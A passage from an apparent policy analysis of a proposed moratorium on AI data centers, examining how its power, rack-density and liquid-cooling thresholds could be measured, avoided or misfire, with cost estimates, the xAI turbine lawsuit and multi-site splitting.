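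Some of these figures are easier to change than others. An owner could contract for 19 megawatts from the grid and get the rest from gas engines. Batteries could cover short peaks, which would lower the reading at the utility's meter without affecting the chips. Owners can also use software to limit how much power chips draw. This usually reduces speed by a smaller percentage than power, so an owner might install 24 megawatts of equipment, limit it to 19.9 and lose less than 17 percent of its speed. Software limits would not change the equipment's rated capacity, so a rule that counts both rated capacity and peak load is harder to avoid.

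Average load is a poor trigger for a construction ban because nobody knows it until the site has run for a while. It is better suited to a rule about total energy use.

Regulators may also struggle to get the figures. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* reports that private contracts with local utilities often conceal how much electricity large cryptocurrency mines use. Federal law allows the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, to demand this information from major energy users. The agency planned a mandatory monthly survey of miners for February to July 2024 but later discontinued it, according to its *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). The Moratorium Act would give the Secretary of Energy stronger tools, including the power to make future permits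 depend on compliance.

### What 20 megawatts can compute

An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's processors, memory and fans. If all 20 megawatts went to H100 servers, the time needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of a recent frontier run, would be:

- **Number of chips:** 20,000 kW ÷ 1.3 kW ≈ 15,400
- **Peak speed:** 15,400 × 989.5 trillion ≈ 1.52 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, for 16-bit arithmetic
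- **Speed in practice:** 40% of that, or about 6.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data
- **Time:** 10²⁶ ÷ (6.1 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 16.4 million seconds, or 190 days

Sites equipped more recently get more computing from each megawatt. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the highest ratio among the four largest sites by power. At this ratio, 20 megawatts of IT power supports 24,700 H100-equivalents, which would finish the same run in 118 days. This assumes that the newer chips do 16-bit arithmetic at half their 8-bit speed, as the H100 does. The newest chips on sale in late 2026 may be even more efficient.

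The next table repeats both calculations for three interpretations of "20 megawatts." It assumes that servers use 88 percent of IT power, as in Epoch AI's estimates for GB200 sites, and that facility power is 1.3 times IT power.

| What the 20 MW includes | H100s | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | H100-equivalents at Abilene's efficiency | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers only | 15,400 | 190 days | 28,100 | 104 days |
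| All computing equipment (IT power) | 13,500 | 216 days | 24,700 | 118 days |
| Whole site (facility power) | 10,400 | 281 days | 19,000 | 154 days |

If the threshold applies to facility power instead of server power and its number stays the same, training takes almost 50 percent longer.

Newer hardware does not always provide more compute per watt. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. At that ratio, the run would take 185 days on 20 megawatts of IT power, compared with 118 days at Abilene's ratio.

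If the threshold refers to facility power, a site just under it could therefore complete a training run of recent frontier size in about five months. Developing a frontier model there would take more than 20 months if, as in Ostrovsky's estimates, the final run used less than a quarter of the project's compute. A developer that copied published methods could skip many of the experiments, so the threshold would slow it less than it would slow a company trying to lead the field.

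### How far frontier sites are above the threshold

The largest AI data centers draw far more than 20 megawatts. The table uses Epoch AI's current figures for the four with the most IT power, and again assumes that chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Site | IT power | Multiple of 20 MW | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 52 | 3.6 days |
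| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 47 | 2.6 days |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 41 | 2.9 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 32 | 3.8 days |

The 96 sites in the database average 157 megawatts of IT power, almost eight times the threshold. Epoch AI looks for large sites, so this average is weak evidence about AI data centers in general. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI compute.

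Frontier sites need so much power because every operation uses energy. At Abilene's efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 57 gigawatt-hours of electricity for the computing equipment. With the same chips and software, the run needs that much energy whether it takes 118 days at 20 megawatts or less than three days at 824 megawatts.

A power threshold therefore limits how fast a site can compute but not how much it can compute in total, since a small site can finish any run given enough time. Waiting is a serious handicap, though, when competitors have 40 or 50 times as much power. A company with 20 megawatts of IT power would need chips that do 47 times as much computation per watt to match Colossus 2. Reaching that efficiency would take about 11 years if efficiency kept doubling every two years.

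Nvidia gave the A800 a slower interconnect but kept all of the arithmetic speed. A company can't cut the power draw of a frontier data center in the same way without losing computing speed. It could divide the computing among several sites, but the chips would still need about as much power in total.

### False alarms

Many other facilities use more than 20 megawatts, including ordinary cloud data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, which they note is probably an undercount. Few AI chip clusters were that large in 2023, so most of these sites must have been doing other work, such as hosting websites, storing files and running business software.

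Cryptocurrency mines are an even clearer case. Miners use a great deal of electricity competing to solve mathematical puzzles that earn them new currency. By early 2024 the U.S. Energy Information Administration had identified 137 mines in the United States. It estimated that the 101 mines whose capacity it knew could draw a combined maximum of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 102 megawatts each, though a few very large mines raise the average.

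Bitcoin miners now use chips built for mining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). These chips cannot train or run AI models, so a 100-megawatt mine full of them has no AI computing capacity. A power threshold high enough to exclude the largest mines would also exclude most AI data centers. Two mines in Rockdale, Texas, may each need up to 500 megawatts, more than the fifth-largest AI site in Epoch AI's database.

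The Rockdale mines occupy the site of a former aluminum smelter. Smelters, chemical plants and other factories that run day and night can draw as much power as a data center. They are easy to rule out because an inspector can tell a smelter from a room full of servers, and most of the rules and bills discussed earlier apply only to data centers. Telling a cloud facility from an AI data center requires inspecting the equipment more closely. A mine can also become an AI data center if its owner replaces the machines and upgrades the cooling and network, and the utility might see little change in the site's load.

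The pattern of power use over time helps a little in identifying AI computing. Most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than at night, while a data center's load is nearly flat. But Koopmanschap and Barten list other users with flat loads, including cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and factories with continuous processes. Some cryptocurrency miners can be distinguished because they switch off when electricity is expensive. Electricity is a miner's main operating cost, whereas an AI company has spent so much on chips that leaving them idle usually costs more than the power.

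Power readings are even less useful for finding out what AI chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say it is difficult to classify chips' work from measurements such as power use. They assume that a government is trying to deceive the inspectors, and a company that is only filing reports would be easier to check. Still, a rule that covers only training would need evidence besides power readings.

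### On-site generation

A site that generates its own electricity may buy little or nothing from a utility. BAAJA's requirement that utilities report what they sell to data centers would then reveal almost nothing about the site. Another bill in Congress, the Preventing Rate Inflation in Consumer Energy Act, would make such sites more common. It would require data centers of a certain size to generate all the electricity they use, according to the Congressional Research Service.

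Other records remain, including gas suppliers' meter readings and the generators' air-quality permits. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI used turbine permits, land-use maps and images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing capacity of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. But if a regulator exempts the generators from permits, there will be no permit record either.

An AI rule can avoid most of this problem by counting the power the site uses, whatever its source. The owner would need meters between the power sources and the equipment, so that the readings include electricity from turbines as well as from the grid. The readings would also exclude idle backup generators.

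### The dispute over xAI's turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, first used portable gas turbines at its original Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The county health department took the view that turbines on a site for less than 364 days did not need its permission. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines there in 2025, and in July of that year the department issued a permit for 15.

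For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In a note quoted by 404 Media, Epoch AI suggests that the company may have wanted faster approval. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would not need permits, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months.

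Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the plaintiffs' description in Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. That weight is more than 2.5 times the usual federal limit of 80,000 pounds for a loaded truck on an interstate highway.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. Its lawyers argue that turbines on trailers count as stationary under federal law, Electrek reports. The complaint lists at least 27 turbines totaling at least 495 megawatts. They average about 18 megawatts each, so one turbine could power a data center just below a 20-megawatt threshold. By June there were 57 turbines, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

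Federal agencies have been inconsistent. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP in the case. But in June 2026 the Justice Department, with support from the Pentagon, asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. The head of the EPA later backed the request, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Joins DOJ’s Legal Defense of Musk’s xAI*.

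On October 19, federal judge Debra Brown let the government join the lawsuit but refused to let it end the case on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). By October 24, the Justice Department had filed a claim asking the court to declare that the government has that authority (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

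On October 30 the judge rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case, holding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, which adopts the federal rules on this point. The state regulator had told xAI that they were, but its view did not bind the court. The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

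Mississippi's permit board again sided with the company after a hearing on November 9 and 10, upholding a permit for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

Like the rear seats in Ford's vans, the trailers were a cheap feature that helped a product qualify for a more favorable legal class. In both cases an agency or court eventually disregarded the feature, but xAI has already benefited from the delay. According to the complaint, the first turbines at Southaven date to August 2025, more than a year before the October ruling. Colossus 2 is now the largest AI data center by compute.

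The possible fines are small compared with the cost of the site. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum for a full year, xAI would owe about $1.2 billion. That is just over 3 percent of the roughly $36 billion that a site the size of Colossus 2 costs by Epoch AI's estimates. An order to shut down the turbines could cost xAI much more.

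The Moratorium Act's power test would be harder to avoid in this way, because it depends on the site's capacity or load, not on how its generators are legally classified. But the bill defines an AI data center as "buildings, equipment, structures, and other stationary items," so an owner could similarly argue that computers on trailers aren't covered. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 12-meter container can house about 100 H100-equivalents. Matching Colossus 2's capacity would take more than 11,000 such containers, so the argument would be more useful to the owner of a site near the threshold than to a frontier developer.

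## Rack density and cooling method as triggers

A frontier developer cannot reduce a site's power below 20 megawatts without giving up most of its computing speed, but power is only part of the Moratorium Act's physical test. A site above that level still falls outside the test if no rack can receive 20 kilowatts and no liquid reaches individual components. The cost of such a redesign depends mostly on why AI racks are so dense.

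### Why AI racks are dense

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, and copper wire is the cheapest way to connect them at full speed. But fast electrical signals fade quickly in copper. At the speeds of current AI chips, a plain copper cable works over about 2 meters, or several meters if it has electronics to boost the signal. Optical fiber reaches much farther, but it needs a transceiver at each end to convert between electricity and light, which adds cost and uses power. Designers therefore pack as many chips as they can within reach of copper. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips with copper in a single rack.

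Some of the data can travel farther without slowing the work much. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. Chips that shared the arithmetic of a single layer had to exchange results many times in each training step, so Meta kept them inside one eight-chip server. Groups of chips that worked on different batches of text combined their results only about once per step, so they could sit far apart, with delays of up to tens of microseconds between them. This kind of training therefore does not require the servers to share a rack.

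The table shows how much power different racks draw. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) finds that 4 to 5 kilowatts is still the most common rack density. The H100 figures come from Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, and the figure for the B300, a newer eight-chip server, from Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*. The GB200 figure is from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

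| What the rack holds | AI chips | Power per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers, most common density | 0 | 4–5 kW |
| One H100 server | 8 | 10.2 kW |
| Two H100 servers | 16 | 20.4 kW |
| Four H100 servers | 32 | 40.8 kW |
| Four B300 servers | 32 | 56 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 145 kW |

Racks are still getting denser. IntuitionLabs, a consulting firm, cites projections of 250 to 900 kilowatts per rack for Nvidia's next generation, and ASHRAE, an engineering society that publishes cooling guidelines for data centers, expects racks to reach a megawatt.

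### How heat leaves a rack

In an air-cooled hall, fans pull cool air through the servers, and the warm air returns to cooling units, usually along the edges of the room. Nvidia's planning guide calls for at least 4.4 cubic meters of air per minute for each kilowatt, so one H100 server needs about 45 cubic meters per minute. At the same rate, a 145-kilowatt rack would need about 645 cubic meters per minute, and air would have to flow through the whole front of the rack at nearly 30 kilometers per hour.

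Fan power also rises with the cube of fan speed, according to Uptime Institute's *Lower density brings server efficiency and cooling gains* (2026), so pushing twice as much air through the same server takes about eight times as much fan power. Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and surveys their operators, suggests using taller servers with larger, slower fans.

A rear-door heat exchanger replaces the back door of the rack with a radiator full of chilled water. Air still carries the heat away from the chips, but the door cools that air before it enters the room. Some doors have their own fans because the radiator can otherwise block airflow, according to Nvidia's answers to customer questions.

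Cold plates are metal plates that take heat directly from the chips through coolant flowing inside them. They rarely cool everything in a rack. The GB200 edition of Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a hybrid system in which air still removes some of the heat. Immersion cooling submerges whole servers in a tank of liquid that does not conduct electricity. Cold plates are more popular than immersion cooling, partly because they fit in standard cabinets, according to *Exploring Liquid Cooling for Next-Gen Business Applications* (Read and Schulz, 2023), an article from the data center company Equinix.

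Liquid cooling leaves operators less time to respond to a failure. Uptime Institute estimates that servers with cold plates can keep running for only a few seconds after coolant stops circulating, while immersion tanks can run for several minutes. Low-density air-cooled halls have several minutes to tens of minutes.

Air cooling has no exact density limit. According to Uptime Institute, the industry consensus is that liquid cooling becomes necessary or worth its cost above 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia calls two H100 servers per rack the "practical maximum" for most air-cooled halls but accepts three or four in halls with extra power and cooling. Its rack layout with four B300 servers, which are also air-cooled, reaches 56 kilowatts. The Moratorium Act's 20-kilowatt threshold is therefore close to where liquid cooling starts to make sense, but well below the density air cooling can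 handle.

### Spreading the same chips over more racks

Nvidia already offers its H100 system in layouts on both sides of the 20-kilowatt threshold. The basic unit is 32 servers with 256 chips, which a customer can fit into 8, 16 or 32 racks. The servers draw 326.4 kilowatts in every case, so the load per rack ranges from 10.2 to 40.8 kilowatts. A rack and its share of the aisles take up about 2.8 square meters, so the densest layout needs about 22 square meters and the sparsest about 90. Nvidia recommends the densest, warning that spreading servers out requires longer cables and may add delay. It also limits the path of each network cable to 50 meters.

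Meta put two H100 servers in each rack of the cluster that trained Llama 3. With Nvidia's own servers, that layout would draw 20.4 kilowatts per rack, just over the threshold. An owner could get below the threshold by cutting each rack's power by 2.5 percent, which would slow the chips by less than 2.5 percent.

The GB200 is harder to spread out because its 72 chips work almost like one large chip. Nvidia also designed a version that divides the chips between two racks, with extra switches and cables to connect them. But splitting the 145 kilowatts evenly would still leave each rack with over 72 kilowatts, more than three times the 20-kilowatt threshold. Getting each rack below the threshold would take at least eight racks, which is too many to connect with short copper cables.

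Amazon's Trainium2 system comes closer. It joins 64 chips across two racks, according to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. An earlier SemiAnalysis article puts each chip at about 500 watts, so the 32 chips in a rack draw about 16 kilowatts. If the rest of the server adds proportionally as much as in Epoch AI's estimates for the GB200, the rack draws about 24 kilowatts. Amazon also offers a 16-chip version that fills half a rack, and a rack holding just one of these would draw about 12 kilowatts.

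The Trainium3 systems give the best evidence of the drawbacks of lower density, because Amazon offers the same chip at two densities. A pair of racks holds 64 chips in the air-cooled version and 144 in the liquid-cooled version. Patel and colleagues find that the power per chip is very similar. Both versions also use about 80 copper cables per chip. The air-cooled version takes up more than twice as much floor per chip, but its main drawback is that fewer chips can exchange data at high speed. Links between racks are slow because only 16 of the 144 active data lanes on each chip lead to the neighboring rack.

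That disadvantage depends on the model's size and the task. Patel and colleagues expect the 64-chip system to be more than enough to generate text with models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, and the larger system to be meaningfully better above 4 trillion. The larger system has little advantage in reading a user's prompt, because that depends mainly on arithmetic speed.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 avoids the limits of copper by linking its 384 chips with 6,912 optical transceivers, 18 for each chip. The system fills 16 racks, 12 for chips and 4 for network switches, and draws about 560 kilowatts, according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. That averages 35 kilowatts per rack, a quarter of the GB200's density, yet the whole system provides 1.7 times as much 16-bit computing.

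Tom's Hardware calculates that the GB200 does 2.3 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, and *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the ratio at 2.6. Most of this gap probably comes from Huawei's less advanced chips. If each transceiver in the network uses 10 watts, the transceivers use about 69 kilowatts in total, only an eighth of the system's power. A company with better chips could use the same kind of network and lose much less efficiency.

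| Design | Chips | Racks | Average per rack | Main cost of spreading out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one server per rack instead of four | 256 | 32 instead of 8 | 10.2 kW instead of 40.8 | Four times the floor space, longer cables |
| GB200, two racks instead of one | 72 | 2 instead of 1 | Over 72 kW instead of 145 | Extra switches and cables |
| Trainium2 | 64 | 2 | About 24 kW | Slow links between racks |
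| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 16 | 35 kW | About an eighth of its power for optical links |

A CloudMatrix system would need about 29 racks to average less than 20 kilowatts per rack. They would fit in two rows of 15, each roughly 9 meters long, which is a short distance for optical fiber. China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* reports that Huawei keeps each group of chips within 10 meters of the central switches, so the larger layout would probably still work. As optical links get cheaper, operators will find it easier to change rack density without losing performance.

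### What counts as one rack

The Moratorium Act, in the text from Senator Sanders's office, refers to "a single server rack" without defining one. Nvidia requires racks that follow EIA-310, an industry standard for rack width and mounting holes. They must be at least 24 inches wide, 44 inches deep and tall enough for 42 standard slots. But the standard does not limit how much power a rack receives, and some AI systems do not follow it. AMD's Helios, for example, has a frame about twice the usual width, and its owner could argue that it is two racks.

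An owner could also bolt two narrow frames together, give each its own power supply and call them separate racks. A court might ignore that arrangement if its only purpose was to avoid the threshold, as the appeals court ignored the rear seats in Ford's vans. It would be harder for a court to treat a Trainium2 system as one rack, because the system works as one machine but fills two racks for ordinary engineering reasons. An immersion tank may contain nothing that looks like a rack, though the bill's liquid-cooling condition would cover it.

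The power that a site can "deliver" to a rack is also ambiguous, because data centers usually supply each rack through more than one circuit. Traditional designs have two circuits, either of which can carry the full load if the other fails. Nvidia's *Cooling and Airflow Optimization* describes a different arrangement for H100 systems, in which each circuit supplies half the load and there is one more than the rack needs. For a rack with one 14-kilowatt B300 server, these are the possible figures:

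| Figure | Calculation | Result | 20 kW or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power the server uses | 14 kW | 14 kW | No |
| Three half-size circuits | 3 × 7 kW | 21 kW | Yes |
| Two full-size circuits | 2 × 14 kW | 28 kW | Yes |

American electrical codes generally let a circuit carry only 80 percent of its rating continuously, so one common type of three-phase circuit, rated at 21.6 kilowatts, can supply only about 17.3 kilowatts around the clock.

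If a court added up the capacity of all the circuits supplying a rack, the rack condition would be much harder to avoid, but it would also cover many more ordinary data centers. A 10-kilowatt rack of web servers with two circuits, each able to carry the full load, would reach the threshold exactly. The more natural reading is probably that the condition refers to the load the designers planned for the rack, since the second circuit is there for emergencies.

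A rule could limit power per square meter of floor instead of power per rack. An owner might then leave part of the hall empty to lower the average, much as Nvidia left silicon unused to lower the H20's performance density. A better definition might add up the power of all the racks whose chips share one high-speed network. That would count a CloudMatrix system as 560 kilowatts however far apart its racks were. But it would count an H100 server as only 10.2 kilowatts, because the server's fastest links connect just eight chips.

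### Air-cooled clusters and the liquid condition

Amazon's New Carlisle site, the largest known AI data center by IT power, appears to use little or no liquid cooling on its chips. The site is part of Project Rainier, a group of Trainium2 clusters. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* gives its size as 500,000 chips in 2025. Converge Digest describes the cooling as mainly air-based, needing water for less than 2 percent of the year.

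Amazon says its buildings in the area rely on outside air for most of the year. That describes how heat leaves the building, so it does not rule out cold plates inside. The hardware is better evidence of air cooling, because air can easily cool a 500-watt chip. An executive at Amazon's cloud division also said in 2024 that nearly all of its data centers used traditional air cooling, according to Fierce Network's *AWS is developing a new high-power AI chip*. Newer buildings at New Carlisle may differ, since Trainium3 has a liquid-cooled version.

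If the racks at New Carlisle draw about 24 kilowatts, the Moratorium Act's physical test would cover a new site like it only because of the rack condition, and only by a small margin. The estimate could be wrong, but the racks would be below the threshold only if everything in them except the AI chips used less than 4 kilowatts.

Liquid cooling has spread more slowly at Amazon than the company once suggested. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon Web Services hints at 1000 Watt next-gen Trainium AI chip*, the same executive hinted in 2024 that Trainium3 might draw more than 1,000 watts per chip, and the company was preparing for liquid cooling. In December 2025, though, Patel and colleagues expected most of the Trainium3 chips that Amazon would install in 2026 to be air-cooled. They explained that few data centers were ready for liquid cooling, so air-cooled systems could start earning money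 sooner.

A site can also use a lot of liquid without meeting the bill's liquid condition, which covers systems that "circulate liquid to individual hardware components" or submerge electronics. A rear-door exchanger would not count because it brings water to the rack, but only air touches the components. Nvidia offered designs for rear doors years before the H100. Its guide for a cluster of 64 DGX-2 servers, an older 16-chip model, listed room air and rear doors as alternative cooling options. A modified design with 96 DGX-2H servers was the 22nd-fastest supercomputer in the world.

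Conversely, a building without water pipes can contain liquid-cooled chips. Some owners install liquid-cooled racks in air-cooled halls by adding a sidecar, a cabinet that cools the liquid with the room's air. Patel and colleagues call sidecars inefficient, but the liquid still reaches the chips, so the bill would cover those chips.

Read literally, the condition might even cover ordinary servers. Many of them use heat pipes, sealed metal tubes in which a little liquid evaporates near the processor, condenses at the cooler end and flows back. A heat pipe therefore circulates liquid to an individual component, although the industry does not call this liquid cooling. Requiring the liquid to come from outside the server would exclude heat pipes, but it would also exclude the few servers that contain small closed loops with their own pumps and cold plates.

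### The cost of escaping both conditions

Keeping every rack below 20 kilowatts also makes it easy to avoid liquid cooling at the components, because racks at that density do not need it. The simplest redesign is to replace GB200 racks with air-cooled B300 servers, one per rack.

A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could use 14-kilowatt racks instead of 145-kilowatt racks and lose about 8 percent of its peak speed. At 145 kilowatts each, it could hold about 690 GB200 racks, which would provide 124,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Stargate Abilene. If servers use 88 percent of IT power, the site could instead run about 6,300 B300 servers at 14 kilowatts each, one per rack. Each B300 chip does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so these servers would provide roughly 114,000 H100-equivalents.

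The cost estimates in the table use Epoch AI's figure of $3.8 billion for a site this size, of which $2.6 billion is for servers and networks and $1.2 billion is for construction. The prices of cabinets, floor space and cables are rough assumptions.

| Change | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| More cabinets | 5,600 at $10,000 each | $56 million |
| More floor space | 15,700 m² at $4,000 each | $63 million |
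| Longer cables | 50,000 chips at $500 each | $25 million |
| More electricity for cooling, over five years | 123,000 MWh a year at $60 each | $37 million |
| Less peak speed | 8% of $2.6 billion | $210 million |
| No liquid cooling system | 5–10% construction premium avoided | −$57 million to −$109 million |
| **Total** | | **About $280–330 million** |

The saving on the last line comes from Uptime Institute's estimate that supporting liquid cooling adds 5 to 10 percent to the capital cost of a new data center. Uptime also finds that packing racks more tightly saves little money above about 20 to 25 kilowatts per rack. The electricity estimate assumes that the site uses 70 percent of its IT capacity on average and that its ratio of facility power to IT power rises from 1.1 to 1.3. ASHRAE considers about 1.1 achievable with liquid cooling, and Donnellan and colleagues find that new data centers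 often reach 1.3 or better with outside air or evaporation.

The redesign would cost about 7 to 9 percent of the price of the site, mostly in lost computing. Many developers would pay that to avoid an indefinite construction ban. The building itself would cost about the same with or without the redesign, since the savings on liquid cooling would offset much of the cost of the extra space and equipment.

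This estimate could be too low because it assumes that a chip in an eight-chip group is as useful as one in a group of 72. That may be nearly true for many training runs, but serving the largest models from small groups is slower. Each additional 10 percent of speed lost would add about $240 million to the cost.

The cost would also rise if the site could not get more electricity. A 130-megawatt connection supports 118 megawatts of IT power at a ratio of 1.1 but only 100 megawatts at 1.3, so the owner would lose 15 percent of the computing capacity to cooling instead of just paying a larger electricity bill. The difference would be smaller at most existing AI sites because 1.3 is already typical there.

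The biggest uncertainty is what hardware is available. The comparison uses two Nvidia systems with similar efficiency. If a newer liquid-cooled system did twice as much computing per watt as the best air-cooled one, the redesign would give up half of the site's compute, worth $1.3 billion. Few frontier developers would accept that. But chipmakers could also respond to the law by designing air-cooled versions of their newest chips for customers who needed them, much as Nvidia designed slower chips when export rules created a market for them.

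A developer with Trainium chips might pay much less. New Carlisle already appears to use air cooling, so a similar site would only have to halve the number of chips in each rack. With 100 megawatts of IT power at about 24 kilowatts per rack, it would need roughly 3,700 extra racks. At the prices in the table, the cabinets and floor space would cost about $78 million, or 2 percent of the site's price, plus the cost of longer cables.

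Either design would fall outside the physical test at any size, from 21 megawatts to a gigawatt, leaving the government to rely on the bill's "at scale" test. Lowering the rack threshold to 10 kilowatts would cover a rack with a single H100 or B300 server, but it would also cover many ordinary data centers.

### How many ordinary data centers would count

The rack condition applies if a site can supply 20 kilowatts to even one rack, so the densest rack matters more than the typical one. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) gives figures for both typical and densest racks. The survey covers facilities around the world, most of them owned by the companies that use them.

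| Threshold | Facilities whose typical rack reaches it | Facilities whose densest rack reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 31% | 75% |
| 20 kW | 11% | 39% |
| 50 kW | 3% | 13% |

A 20-kilowatt threshold covers more than three times as many facilities when it applies to any single rack as when it applies to the typical rack. The power condition excludes many of these facilities, since only 24 percent of all facilities have at least 30 megawatts of IT capacity. If dense racks were equally common in small and large facilities, about 9 percent of all facilities would have both 30 megawatts and a 20-kilowatt rack. The true share is probably higher, because large facilities have more racks and so are more likely to have a dense one.

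Most of these dense racks do not run AI. When Uptime Institute asked operators which applications drove the highest densities, 59 percent named business software such as databases, 21 percent named training generative AI, and 21 percent named inference. Operators could choose more than one answer. Donnellan and colleagues add that business software and virtual desktops are the main drivers of density in racks below 50 kilowatts, while scientific computing and AI training are the main drivers in racks above that. A 50-kilowatt threshold would therefore identify AI better, but it would miss every H100 layout that Nvidia lists.

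Ordinary servers are also drawing more power. Uptime Institute expects servers with two general-purpose processors to approach 2 kilowatts under heavy workloads. About ten of them would reach the 20-kilowatt threshold, and a rack often holds 16 or more. In the 2026 survey, 70 percent of operators planned to build or upgrade space for dense equipment within a year, so false alarms are likely to increase.

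Estimates of average rack density vary widely. Donnellan and colleagues report that the typical rack averages 11 kilowatts across facilities, or 7.8 if a few very dense facilities are excluded. Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* cites a survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, that found an average of 27 kilowatts in 2026, up from 16 in 2025 and 7 in 2021. The surveys reached different groups of operators, and a few racks above 100 kilowatts can raise an average considerably. AFCOM's 2026 average is above the Moratorium Act's threshold.

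Liquid cooling is a somewhat better sign of AI. Uptime Institute (2025) found that 22 percent of operators used direct liquid cooling in at least some of their data centers, while 75 percent used air from units around the edges of the room. But scientific supercomputers have long used liquid cooling too. El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, draws about 30 megawatts and cools its processors with liquid, so a new machine like it would meet the whole physical test. Such a machine would be only a partial false alarm, because its processors could also train AI models.

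Immersion-cooled bitcoin mines are clearer false positives. At Rockdale, the mining company Riot Platforms has filled whole buildings with tanks of submerged mining machines. The site meets both the power and liquid-cooling conditions, but the machines cannot run AI. A rule could exclude such mines by requiring the site to contain AI chips, which an inspector could check by opening a tank.

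## Dividing compute among several sites

A developer can also stay under a 20-megawatt threshold by putting the same chips in several smaller facilities. At 1.3 watts of facility power per watt of IT power, the chips in Colossus 2 would fill about 62 sites of 20 megawatts each. Whether this works depends on when the law adds together the power of separate sites and on how well chips in different places can train one model.

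### When the Moratorium Act counts several sites as one

In the text from Senator Sanders's office, the Moratorium Act adds sites together only if they are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected" and are owned or operated by the same entity or by a group of entities under common control. The table applies this rule to five hypothetical arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does the bill add up the power? |
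|---|---|
| Two 15 MW buildings on neighboring lots, owned by two subsidiaries of one company | Yes |
| One 40 MW building with ten unrelated tenants | Yes, because one landlord owns the building |
| Two 15 MW buildings on neighboring lots, with unrelated landlords and the same AI company as tenant | Only if the tenant "operates" both |
| Two 15 MW sites 80 km apart, with one owner and a private fiber-optic cable between them | Only if the cable makes them "otherwise connected" |
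| 15 MW leased in each of four cities from four landlords | Almost certainly not |

"Otherwise connected" can't include every kind of connection, because the internet connects nearly all data centers, and all of a cloud company's sites in the country would then be one facility. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the specific words before it, and "contiguous" and "adjacent" both describe physical closeness. A shared substation or a private road between nearby lots would therefore probably count, but a cable to another city probably would not. Excluding the cable would be a poor result for an AI rule, because a fast cable lets two sites train a model together.

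The bill doesn't define "control" either. An AI company could ask unrelated investors to build and own the sites, then sign long leases for all of them. The word "operated" partly covers this case, since a tenant that runs its own chips in two neighboring buildings arguably operates part of both. But a company that rents computing from cloud providers doesn't own or operate the data centers. If it divides a training run among several providers, each knows only about its own part. Ansari compares this to "structuring," splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule.

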